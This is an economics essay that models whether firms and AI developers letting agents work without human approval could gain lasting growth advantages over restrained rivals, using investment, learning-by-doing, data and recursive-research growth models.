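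Chips and power plants can be scarce for a few years at a time because factories and grids take time to build. The standard theory of investment predicts that spending surges after a productivity jump and then slows, but AI companies' spending has accelerated. Wachter and Wachter suspect that manufacturing lead times and power infrastructure are part of the reason. Such shortages slow the reinvestment loop but don't stop it. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that investment delays would not prevent explosive growth as long as the world could expand its capital by 30% a year, compared with about 15% in China's best years.

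Human tasks are the tightest constraint. Where people remain weak links, a fixed amount of human work caps the output that more capital can produce, and B falls towards zero. The loop can then continue only if automation also advances. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which accumulating data and capital advance automation until capital dominates production and labour hardly matters. Output in that model becomes infinite in finite time, but this result requires the last tasks to be automated as reliably as the early ones were.

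Even a permanent ceiling on output can be very high. With σ at 0.5 and a tenth of tasks left to people, the limit was ten times the original output. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the people and equipment freed from the automated tasks could move into the remaining tenth, which would raise output another tenfold. A one-time hundredfold increase spread over twenty years means growth of about 26% a year during that period. They consider this their weakest argument for explosive growth, partly because it assumes an unlimited supply of AI for every task AI can do. They estimate that the computing hardware of 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers.

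### Why a firm can grow faster than a country, for a while

A firm can hire people and buy chips from the rest of the economy, so its growth is limited by money rather than by the shortage of labour that stops Solow's loop. Without outside finance, its capital grows at a rate equal to its return on capital times the share of profit it keeps. If it earns 20% and keeps half, its capital grows by 10% a year.

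A modest premium can change this rate a lot. A firm with $100 million in sales, $90 million in costs and $50 million in capital earns the 20% return. If autonomy lets it produce 20% more at the same cost, and the price holds, sales rise to $120 million and profit triples to $30 million. The return is now 60%, and capital can grow by 30% a year. As long as the higher return lasts, the one-time productivity gain raises the firm's growth rate.

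The extra profit lasts until the price falls. The firm has to find buyers for its extra output, and competitors that adopt the same methods add more. A price cut of one-sixth would bring sales back to $100 million and pass the whole gain on to customers. A smaller cut would endanger a competitor that held back on autonomy. At 10%, that competitor would lose all its profit, while the leader would still make $18 million, nearly double what it earned before it adopted autonomy.

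The size of its market also limits a firm's growth. A firm with a tenth of its market that grows 20 percentage points a year faster than the market would have all of it in less than twelve years. After that, it can grow only as fast as the market does unless it enters other markets. A company could in principle keep outgrowing the rest of the economy only if it kept entering new markets, which it might do if its agents could do any kind of work. Its managers would still have to hire, set priorities and deal with customers, so their time would also limit its growth. Autonomy should ease that limit somewhat, because agents that need less direction leave managers more time.

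### Investors can fund the laggard

The loop assumes that a firm invests its own earnings, but firms can also raise money from investors. In Wachter and Wachter's model, investors around the world supply as much capital as firms can use at the required rate of return. How much a firm invests then depends on what investors expect the next dollar of capital to earn, not on the firm's past profit.

Oracle had the smallest capital budget of the five companies in 2022, at $5 billion, but it forecast $65 billion for 2026, a thirteenfold increase. Amazon's spending roughly tripled over the same years, from $64 billion to $200 billion. In February 2026, Oracle arranged a $50 billion financing programme to pay for the next stage of building. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a BIS bulletin, predicts that AI companies will pay for more of their investment with debt and less from operating cash flow.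 Some of the money returns to the cloud companies that invest it, because they buy stakes in AI developers that commit to renting their computers. Fortune (2026) calls this circular financing.

Outside finance cannot erase the premium. If the restrained rival is less productive, investors will give it less capital, because its returns fall to the required rate at a lower level of investment. With α at one third, the leader ends up with 1.31 times as much capital per worker, the same ratio that Solow's loop produces. Outside finance helps both sides reach that ratio faster, and the restrained rival does not keep falling further behind merely because its profits are lower.

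Open capital markets protect a restrained rival only while returns to capital diminish. If a machine always produced 20% more for the leader, however many machines the leader already had, investors would have no reason to stop moving money to the leader. The rival would then have to fund its growth from its own savings, or its government would have to keep capital from leaving.

### Anthropic's third quarter

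Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is an unusually fast-growing example. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the figures from the company's updated prospectus for a stock-market listing.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
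| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Revenue had been only $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. But revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter after rising by about $6.8 billion in the second, so a larger base does not fully explain the slower percentage growth, though one quarter is too little to establish a trend.

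Outside money has paid for much of Anthropic's expansion. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that investors had put in $65 billion in a single funding round by the time the company was on course for its first profitable quarter. Anthropic said it would use the money partly to expand its computing capacity. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. It had also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Jeong (2026), in a Korean report on the same filing, adds that $69.8 billion of those commitments falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. Anthropic is committing this money because it expects to grow, and it can do so only because investors expect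 that growth too.

The accounts show two of the limits on compounding. First, scarce chips made the next round of expansion more expensive. Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts, although a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed. Second, lower prices, through new models and contractual discounts, reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have led to these lower prices.

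Over the full year, however, the figures look better than diminishing returns would suggest. Jeong reports that revenue rose by 1,127% while computing and infrastructure costs rose by 382%, so each dollar of those costs brought in about two and a half times as much revenue as a year earlier. Better models, fuller use of machines or a shift from training models to selling access to them could each explain this increase. Anthropic's longer contracts may also bring its costs down again as new data centres open.

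None of this measures the autonomy premium. Anthropic sells AI as well as using it, so its revenue mostly reflects what customers will pay for Claude. Demand for its models could have produced the same growth without its own agents' help, and those agents could have made its staff far more productive without visibly affecting these numbers. The accounts also don't include a comparable company that kept people in the loop. They show that a company can grow very fast on outside capital, but not that autonomy would let it keep outgrowing a restrained competitor.

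Demirer and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues both measured gains that faded, which suggests a one-time gain, but neither study tests reinvestment. Open-source projects have no profits to invest in machines, and a few months is too short to build a data centre. A proper test would compare firms' investment and sales over several years, before and after some of them let agents work alone. Even the earliest adopters of autonomous agents have had little time to reinvest their gains.

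## Systems that improve with time and with use

An autonomy premium of 20% in the first year could grow in later years. AI systems get better every year, and a firm that relies on them more heavily may gain more from each improvement. The firm can switch to a better model whenever a supplier releases one, or it can learn from running its own agents. That experience is harder for a rival to acquire than a new model, which any firm can buy.

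### Handing a task to something that improves

Suppose a firm has people approve each step its agents take. The agents get faster with every new model, but the people keep approving steps at about the same speed. If another firm automates approval, that task gets faster too. The productivity premium from autonomy can therefore grow even if both firms buy identical models.

Jones and Tonetti measured how much this mattered for earlier kinds of automation. In their model, firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. If machines improve gradually, a firm switches when the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. All the gain comes later, as the machine improves at the task faster than people would have.

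The coding studies found the opposite pattern, with the largest gain right after adoption. But autonomous agents became available suddenly, and by then they may already have been cheaper than people at many tasks. That would produce an initial jump, which Jones and Tonetti's approach allows for. Thirty weeks of data would be too short to show the gain growing slowly afterwards.

In their accounts, total factor productivity grows each year by

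b + s·(m − h)

where m and h are the rates at which machines and people improve at their tasks, s is capital's share of income, and b combines h with all other sources of growth. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, b is −0.1%, s is 0.35 and the gap m − h is 3.6 percentage points, which gives growth of 1.2% a year. The gap is at least 3.2 points in every sector they studied and 9.5 points in computers and electronics. People improve slowly in these figures partly because official statistics count better education separately. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate without a computer writes essays or inverts matrices much better today than in 1950.

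An example with two rivals shows how such a gap affects the premium. Each spends 20% of its costs on directing AI, but the leader uses machines for this work and the restrained rival uses people. Machines and people cost the same on the first day, machines then improve 3.6 points a year faster, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. The table shows the leader's output as a multiple of its rival's, with the quantities of labour and machines held fixed.

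| Years after the handover | People also do another 40% of the work at both firms | Machines do all the other work at both firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 35 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.47 | 8.1 |
| Long run | 1.50 | no limit |

If both firms still depend on people for other work, the widening premium is a level effect that takes decades to appear. If directing is the only human task left, the gap eventually widens by about 3.6% a year, which is a growth effect. With the computer industry's gap of 9.5 points, the ratio after 35 years would be 1.46 in the first case and 6.4 in the second.

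### What a freeze would have cost

Jones and Tonetti also calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but American businesses had never given them any new tasks. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, or about 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points a year. Productivity in 2023 would have been about half its actual level.

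Because of weak links, better machines could not have made up for the freeze. Capital earned 42% of income in 2023, but would have earned almost nothing in the frozen economy because its tasks would have become so cheap. This has partly happened with computers, whose share of American business income peaked at about 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, although firms use far more computing power.

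A restrained rival would lose less than the 87%, because it would keep automating most of its work and freeze only the directing and approving. The loss is also smaller over shorter periods. Freezing automation in 1987 would have reduced productivity growth up to 2017 by 50% in the software industry and 20% in the computer industry.

These estimates depend on a shaky measurement. No official statistics record what share of tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one over the decades. It estimated that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half as fast, the gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. Lowering the elasticity of substitution from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the loss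 from the freeze to 57%.

The figures have also changed between drafts. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the gap at 5 points or more. Balsinde's summary of their February seminar, in *Past Automation and Future AI*, attributes around half of past growth to automation. Machines have very likely improved faster than people at the tasks they do, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Why growth would speed up slowly

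Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth with a feedback loop. Higher output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

In a second simulation, the whole economy automates as the computer industry has. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a mathematical result, not a forecast. It means growth would keep speeding up until something outside the model stopped it.

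The outcome depends on how strongly automation feeds back on itself. In the model, the strength of the feedback is roughly

(h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here h is again the rate at which people improve (0.5% a year in the simulations), x is the share of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year, σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks (0.3) and g is the growth of total output (3%). Growth settles at a steady rate if the value is below one and explodes if it is above one. The historical automation rate of 1.7% gives a value of about 1, while the computer industry's rate of 4% gives about 2. Weak links slow the process because a lower σ weakens the feedback.

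This makes the long-run forecast fragile. Jones and Tonetti's full calculation for the historical case gives 0.95, just under the threshold, and by the formula above, an automation rate of 2% would cross it. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually rise to 19% a year, though the rise would be very slow. The forecast for the next few decades is less sensitive. In the historical case, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether or not firms can ever automate the last 3% of tasks.

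Jones later updated these numbers in slides for a May 2026 talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The historical case is only a tenth of a percentage point faster. The fast case, now labelled "Moore's Law Everywhere", reaches 13% growth instead of just under 10%.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) describes another of Jones's calculations, in which GDP would rise by 19% over a few decades if AI replaced all cognitive labour and that labour made up half of the economy's inputs. This result corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2. GDP would double if the elasticity were 0.5, so much of the pessimism comes from a parameter that economists know only roughly.

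### Whether the model automates too slowly

The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, more than twice Jones's fastest case. They disagree mostly about robots. Bayesian Investor thinks general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker around 2030, whereas Jones's historical case implies the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor replies that machines will soon do whichever of these tasks growth requires. The remaining weak links would then be things like energy, and slow human improvement would no longer hold output back.

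The evidence for this forecast about robots comes mainly from software, where AI has been completing longer and longer tasks. The objection to the data is stronger, because Jones and Tonetti's figures end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, and don't cover autonomous agents.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model's structure. In the model, new ideas improve productivity across all tasks at once, although firms have strong incentives to aim research at whatever is holding them back. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, and no digital workers whose numbers could grow with investment. Coey doubts that research will keep responding to effort as it did before AI.

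Firms have always had reason to remove their bottlenecks, so the historical automation rate already includes the results of those efforts. This weakens the point about incentives. Digital workers are a more serious omission. If firms could add them as easily as they add servers, slow human improvement would no longer limit output. The restrained rival would then belong in the right-hand column of the table, with only its own people holding it back.

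### Who can buy the improvement

Any firm can buy a better model, so a lead that comes from bought-in improvement lasts only as long as the rival's restraint. The restrained rival misses out on the improvement only in the tasks it has kept for people. If it hands over the directing after 35 years, it can buy machines with 35 years of improvement built in, and the 25% gap in the table's middle column closes as soon as it has reorganised its work.

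*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) separates the gain from making new technology from the gain from using it. When software makers become more productive, they raise a country's productivity directly, in proportion to the size of their sector. Firms in other industries gain when they invest in the improved software. Together, these two effects of software accounted for half of the 2% annual growth in American labour productivity between 2017 and 2024.

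Such gains may come faster than they did with earlier technologies because the software sector is already large. It makes up about 4% of GDP in some economies, a share that steam-engine production reached only in the 1860s, about a century after the technology appeared.

Access to the same technology does not guarantee the same benefit. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that AI could add as much as 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States but about 0.3 points in Europe. European firms can buy American software, but in the 2010s Europe built up software capital more slowly and its measured productivity grew less. A restrained state whose firms are slow to invest could fall behind in the same way, even where its rules allow autonomy.

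### The learning curve

Firms also get better at things by doing them. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. Economists write this learning curve as

c(N) = c(1)·N^(−b)

where c(N) is the cost of the Nth unit and b sets the speed of learning. A 20% fall per doubling means that b is about 0.32.

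A head start in experience shrinks in relative terms as long as both sides keep producing. Suppose the leader has four years of output behind it, its rival has one, and both now produce the same amount each year. The rival's unit cost is 56% higher at first. After ten years, the leader has fourteen years of output and the rival has eleven, and the rival's unit cost is 8% higher. After thirty years it is 3% higher, although the leader is still three years ahead.

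If the leader always produces twice as much as its rival, the ratio of their total experience approaches two to one and the rival's cost settles 25% above the leader's, which is a level effect. The cost gap keeps widening only if the leader's output also keeps growing faster, so learning in this case amplifies an existing difference in growth. If the leader's output grows ten percentage points a year faster, the cost gap eventually widens by about 3.2% a year.

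Learning can itself create the difference if lower costs bring in enough new sales. Suppose each firm's price is proportional to its cost, and a 1% price cut raises its sales by ε%. Its yearly sales are then proportional to N^(bε). The firms' experience converges if bε is below one, but if bε is above one, growth is hyperbolic and the firm with more experience grows faster. With a 20% learning curve, the threshold for ε is about 3.1, which means a 20% price cut would have to double sales to reach it.

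Demand for most products responds much less than that. A firm can get such a response by taking customers from a competitor, but once it has taken them all, further growth depends on demand in the whole market.

### Learning that runs out and learning that does not

Kenneth Arrow's *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962) treated experience as a source of economic growth. Arrow thought that repeating the same task brings sharply diminishing returns, so continued learning needs new problems. In his model, new machines supply these problems, and he measured experience by total past investment. Long-run growth still depends on the growth of the workforce, which the learning rate multiplies.

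In Alwyn Young's model, from *Learning by Doing and the Dynamic Effects of International Trade* (1991), learning on each product eventually stops, but some of what people learn carries over to more advanced products. A country keeps progressing as long as it moves on to products where there is still more to learn. Free trade can therefore speed up technical progress in a richer country and slow it in a poorer one, by shifting the poorer country's workers into simple goods where learning has already stopped.

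In the 1988 paper that distinguished level from growth effects, Lucas also assumed that skill in making each product grows without limit, in proportion to the work devoted to it. In his model, countries specialise in what they are already good at, and practice reinforces that specialisation. If people learn more from making some products than others, countries can grow at different rates permanently. Lucas knew that learning on any single product tends to run out, and treated his assumption as a simplified description of a world where new products keep arriving and skills learned on older ones carry over to them.

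Paul Krugman's *The Narrow Moving Band, the Dutch Disease, and the Competitive Consequences of Mrs. Thatcher* (1987) shows that a country's lead in an industry can become permanent without widening forever. The country that makes a product gains experience and becomes harder to displace, but other countries pick up part of what it learns. The ratio of its productivity to theirs in that industry therefore levels off.

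Young's model suggests that the range of work matters more than its volume for a firm with autonomous agents. The firm will probably learn little more from a million routine bug fixes than from the first hundred thousand. If it keeps giving its agents new kinds of work, it could go on learning after a rival that allows autonomy only for routine jobs has stopped.

### Data from agents at work

Agents leave detailed records of what they tried and whether it worked. In *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) describe how a firm benefits from records like these. Each period, the firm chooses a production technique without knowing which is best, and the quality of its product falls as its choice gets further from the best one. Every sale produces data about the best technique, so a firm with more data makes better products, sells more and collects still more data.

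This loop can give a data-poor firm increasing returns, so that growth speeds up as data accumulates. A new firm's output then follows an S-shaped path, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Around the middle of the curve, a small lead in data can grow into a large one. Some firms get stuck at the bottom because they sell too little to learn much. Others sell at a loss to collect data, as Farboodi and Veldkamp suggest Amazon did when it lost $2.8 billion in its early years.

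Returns then diminish, because data can at most reduce a firm's prediction errors to zero. If an estimate starts with an expected squared error of 1, and each observation is as noisy as that first guess, the error after n observations is 1/(1 + n). The first ten observations remove 91% of the error, and the next ninety remove only another 8%. Some events are also unpredictable however much data a firm has. Farboodi and Veldkamp conclude that data alone can sustain growth only if perfect foresight would make output infinite and nothing in the economy is truly random.

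In their model, old data also loses value because the best technique keeps changing. This further weakens an early lead, because a rival can collect up-to-date data by producing now. For AI agents, a new model or a change in a customer's software could make last year's records much less useful.

A firm that has people check its agents' work also collects data. In *Data-Driven Automation*, a task produces data whether people or machines do it, so workers train their own replacements. Records of people approving, rejecting and correcting an agent's steps might be more informative than records of the agent working alone, because they show where it went wrong. However, a firm that lets its agents work unchecked has more records and sees what happens when nobody intervenes. The coding studies do not settle which kind of data improves agents faster.

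### When a lead in data lasts

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model an incumbent and an entrant that both improve their products by learning from customers. The firms compete on price in every period and can sell below cost to attract the customers they need to learn from. The entrant wins if

s(E) − s(I) ≥ Δ

where s(E) and s(I) are what the entrant's and the incumbent's products are worth to customers without any learning. Δ is the average future value of the incumbent's learning minus the entrant's, with later periods counting for less. It depends on how much each firm can still learn as well as on how much it already knows.

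Suppose the two products are otherwise equally good. Learning has added 10 to the value of the incumbent's product and can add no more. The entrant has a better algorithm. Its learning adds nothing at first, but the added value rises by 5 with each period of sales, up to a maximum of 15. If firms value each period at 90% of the one before, the entrant's learning is worth 12.2 per period on average, so it can afford to subsidise its first customers and takes the market. If they value each period at only 50% of the one before, the entrant's learning is worth 4.4 and the incumbent keeps its lead.

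In this model, a firm that wins one period wins every later one, because each win adds to its learning. This result resembles lock-in, and it comes from the model's price competition, in which one firm takes the whole market. Real markets usually have several firms, and a losing firm that keeps some customers can keep learning.

Some products stop improving with use much sooner than others. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright compare thermostats with driver-assistance systems. A smart thermostat learns its owner's preferences quickly, which helps explain why Nest, the first to make one, faces strong competitors. A driver-assistance system may need moderate mileage to reach 90% accuracy and far more to reach 99.99%. The last few percentage points are worth the most because rare situations, such as dust storms, can kill people.

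Agents that work alone resemble the driver-assistance system more than the thermostat. A person who checks every step can catch a rare mistake, but an agent working alone has to handle the rare case itself. Experience with unusual situations is therefore worth more to a firm that gives its agents autonomy. Such a firm's lead could last longer than a typical learning curve suggests, at least in work where mistakes are expensive.

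A supplier's advantage also depends on which customers benefit from what its agent learns. If an agent learns one customer's procedures, that customer has a reason to stay, but the supplier gains no advantage in attracting new ones. If experience with one customer improves the agent for all of them, the supplier gains an advantage across the market. Hagiu and Wright think a combination of both kinds of learning protects a supplier best.

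### Who keeps what the agents learn

Learning from use can give a firm an advantage over its rivals only if the lessons stay inside the firm. *Data-Driven Automation* points out that firms can copy a trained AI model at scale, within and between companies. If a supplier trains its next model on its customers' work, the mistakes the leader's agents make this year will improve the model the restrained rival buys next year. A contract that bars the supplier from using the data would keep more of the benefit with the leader, but the leader would then have to train its own system or adapt a purchased one.

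Better models can also make what a firm has learned from its users obsolete. Speech-recognition software once needed training on each user's voice, and the leading product, Nuance's Dragon, became more accurate the longer a person used it. Hagiu and Wright describe how later systems, trained in advance on existing databases, could understand almost any speaker with little or no further training. Many companies could suddenly offer good speech recognition, and years of training on individual users' voices lost most of their value.

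A firm whose agents have spent two years learning its routines faces the same risk if the next general model can learn them in a day. Improvements in purchased models benefit every firm that has delegated the task to them, and can erase the advantage an early adopter gained from its own experience.

Farboodi and Veldkamp describe one use of data that avoids these limits. If each period's data helps a firm improve on the product it already has, the gains accumulate, and data can sustain growth. This requires data from ordinary business to be useful for discovering new technology. An AI developer might meet that condition if records of its agents' work helped it build better agents.

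## How faster research could turn a step into lasting growth

When an AI developer learns from its agents' records how to build better agents, it is using those agents for research. Unlike bug fixing, research can compound, because one discovery may make the next easier. It can also get harder, because researchers tend to find the easy ideas first. Whether autonomy in research gives a lasting growth advantage depends on which effect is stronger, and economists compare the two using a single equation.

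### The research equation

In the version of Charles Jones's model that economists now apply to AI, technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = θ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI software, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes A to be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. By one simple measure, training a model to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was 700 times as fast in 2026 as in 2019, so A rose 700-fold.

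R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and θ is the productivity of that effort. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because some of them chase the same ideas. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see in the growth rate, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

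g = θ·R^λ / A^β

When β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth that a given research effort produces. Ideas never get harder to find if β is zero, as in Romer's model, so constant effort sustains constant growth.

When β is above zero, growth stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β. If research effort grows at rate n, technology therefore settles at a growth rate of λn/β. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) estimates β from past growth in research effort and technology. For about four decades after 1971, the number of transistors on a chip grew by 35% a year, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold, or roughly 7% a year. With λ at 1, this implies a β of about 0.2. For the American economy as a whole, β is about 3, so ideas have been getting harder to find much faster there than in chip design.

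### A better way of doing research

Suppose two developers start with the same technology and expand their research effort at the same rate. One lets its AI agents run experiments without waiting for approval, which multiplies its research productivity θ by m. Benjamin Jones (2025) shows that the size of this gain depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the surrounding bottlenecks are.

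If m is 1.2, the leader's technology immediately grows 20% faster than before. But as the leader gets ahead, it reaches the harder ideas sooner, and its growth drifts back towards λn/β. Since θ does not appear in that expression, the long-run growth rate is the same for both developers. The leader keeps a level gain of

m^(1/β)

For a 20% rise in research productivity, this is 6% if β is 3, 20% if β is 1 and 149% if β is 0.2.

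Close to the long-run path, the extra growth fades with a half-life of ln(2)/(λn). If λ is 1 and research effort grows by 4% a year, the half-life is about 17 years. If β is also 1, the leader is 10% ahead after 17 years, 15% ahead after 35 and eventually 20% ahead. If research input triples every year, roughly as it has at AI companies recently, the half-life is under eight months. With β still at 1, technology also triples every year, so the leader's final 20% lead equals two months of progress.

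The return to the long-run path is not always smooth. Le Van and colleagues show that a large stock of knowledge can make new ideas so hard to find that innovation falls sharply and the stock shrinks. Ideas then become easier to find, and research rises above its long-run level.

To keep growing faster than its rival, the leader would have to keep expanding its research effort faster. Jones considers whether better researchers could replace more researchers, and thinks it unlikely. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive and everybody studies for twenty years, their advantage over untrained workers is fixed, which is another level effect. Software that does research has no such limit on its training, and its own research can make each generation better than the last.

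### When the technology does the research

To describe automated research, we can replace R in the equation with

R = A^η·Z

where Z is a fixed stock of chips and η measures how much more research the same chips do when technology improves. If A is efficiency and η is 1, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers.

Holding Z fixed isolates the feedback loop that can run fastest. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that a developer can use better AI for research almost immediately, whereas better chips typically take years of manufacturing and construction. Earlier technologies also helped improve themselves, as when engineers used faster computers to design faster chips. But AI could do a growing share of the research itself, so each advance would speed up more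 of the process.

Substituting the new expression for R gives a growth rate of

g = θ·Z^λ·A^(−b), where r = λη/β and b = β(1 − r)

The returns to research, r, is the number of times automated research capacity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If λ and η are both 1 and β is 1.5, doubling cumulative research multiplies technology, and with it research capacity, by 2^(1/1.5), or 1.6. That is less than one doubling, so r is below 1 (0.67). The next doubling of cumulative research requires twice as much work from a workforce only 1.6 times as large, so it takes longer. If β is instead 0.9, capacity rises 2.2-fold, r is 1.11, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

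If two rivals start with equal chips and equal technology and differ only in θ, which autonomy makes 20% higher for the leader, the leader makes the same progress as its rival in five-sixths of the time. After five years it has the technology its rival will have after six, and after ten years the technology its rival will have after twelve. The value of r determines how much technology improves in that extra time.

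If r is below one, b is positive and growth slows as technology advances. The technology of each rival then follows

A^b = A₀^b + b·θ·Z^λ·t

where A₀ is the starting level. After a long time the starting level hardly matters, so A^b is 1.2 times as high for the leader and the ratio of the two technologies settles at 1.2^(1/b). That is 1.44 if b is 0.5 and 6.2 if b is 0.1. If r is exactly one, b is zero and neither rival slows down. The leader's growth rate stays 20% higher permanently, so autonomy has a growth effect. If r is above one, growth speeds up for both, but the leader is always further along. Its growth rate pulls away from the rival's, which is hyperbolic growth.

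The table shows the leader's technology as a multiple of the rival's. It assumes that λ and η are 1 and that the rival's technology initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, or 2.7-fold.

| Years elapsed | r = 0.67 (b = 0.5) | r = 0.91 (b = 0.1) | r = 1 (b = 0) | r = 1.11 (b = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 2.6 | 7.4 | infinite since year 8.3 |
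| 20 | 1.40 | 3.5 | 55 | infinite |
| Long run | 1.44 | 6.2 | no limit | infinite |

The four cases differ greatly after ten years, but after one year they are almost indistinguishable, and a rival watching the leader's progress would have trouble telling which one applied.

When r is close to the threshold of 1, its distance from the threshold matters more than whether the gain counts as a level effect or as lasting faster growth. After ten years, the leader is ahead by a factor of 6.1 if r is 0.99, 7.4 if r is 1, and 9.5 if r is 1.01. The gain at 0.99 is strictly a level effect, but that would matter little to a restrained rival. The leader's long-run advantage in that case would be a factor of about 83 million, so some physical limit would stop progress first.

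These are ratios of technology, and output would usually differ by less because weak links in the rest of the economy limit what better technology can add. The calculation also assumes that the rivals keep their discoveries to themselves. Jones warns against applying the equation to single countries because places like Luxembourg and Singapore also grow from ideas developed elsewhere.

### When restraint changes the returns

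The example puts the whole effect of autonomy into θ, so both rivals have the same r. Keeping people in the loop could also lower r itself. Suppose people directing the research always account for a fifth of research costs at the restrained developer, and that its research effort is

R = (A^η·Z)^0.8 · L^0.2

where L is a fixed number of people. A 1% improvement in technology now adds only 0.8η% to research effort, so r falls by a fifth. If the leader's r is 1.1, its rival's is 0.88. The leader's progress speeds up while the rival's slows down, although they have the same chips and started with the same software. This is a much worse position for the rival than a 20% lower θ.

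Even this formula lets people and machines substitute for each other fairly easily. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes substitution harder. The basic equation adds all research effort into one total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks that must all be done, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) below one, and separates two kinds of AI progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the research output per unit of computing on those tasks.

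In the model, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as A^(−μ), and efficiency grows as A^η. With fixed chips and a fixed staff, progress speeds up without limit only if

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The first expression is r from the previous section, applied here only to efficiency. The second is the corresponding return for capability. Fast progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other, and the smaller of the two returns determines the long-run pattern of growth.

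Efficiency alone fails because of weak links. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research capacity can never exceed

L·(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

however much automated labour is available. L stands for what the human staff could do without AI. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling is 100 times L when people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, and 400 times L when they have to do a twentieth. The ceiling therefore has to keep rising through further automation, and rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

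With a fixed stock of chips, teaching AI new tasks cannot sustain faster growth by itself, because it spreads the same computing over more tasks. If the chips can do three times as much work as the staff, people and machines together have four times the staff's capacity, however many tasks AI learns. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they increase the number of automated researchers.

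The two-part condition can be met even if AI never does every task. The human share of tasks can shrink towards zero without reaching it, so the outcome depends on how fast tasks are automated. Earlier researchers had usually assumed that research was fully automated and studied what would follow. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency is closer to the threshold than capability is.

Tadepalli's definitions differ slightly from everyday use. An AI model that writes better code with the same amount of computing counts as more efficient, because Tadepalli assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within a single task. Computing includes only what is used to run automated researchers. Training new models and testing ideas also require chips, and a shortage of chips for that work could stop an acceleration that satisfies both conditions.

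Whether a restrained developer can sustain faster growth depends on the kind of supervision it uses. A permanent rule that people must do a tenth of the research tasks sets μ to zero. Research capacity then levels off at 100 times L if σ is 0.5, and growth fades as ideas get harder to find, even if a rival without the rule keeps accelerating. If people instead approve a whole week's experiments at once, and later a whole project, their share of the work can keep shrinking. The restrained developer might then still meet both conditions, with its caution mainly lowering θ.

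### How long each round takes

The infinite values in the table are a sign that the equation stops describing reality at some point. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anybody working on such models expects literal infinity. Ord also faults the equation for treating research as a continuous process in which each small improvement immediately speeds up the next. In practice, a developer has to build a better system before using it, and Ord calls the time each round takes the "generation time".

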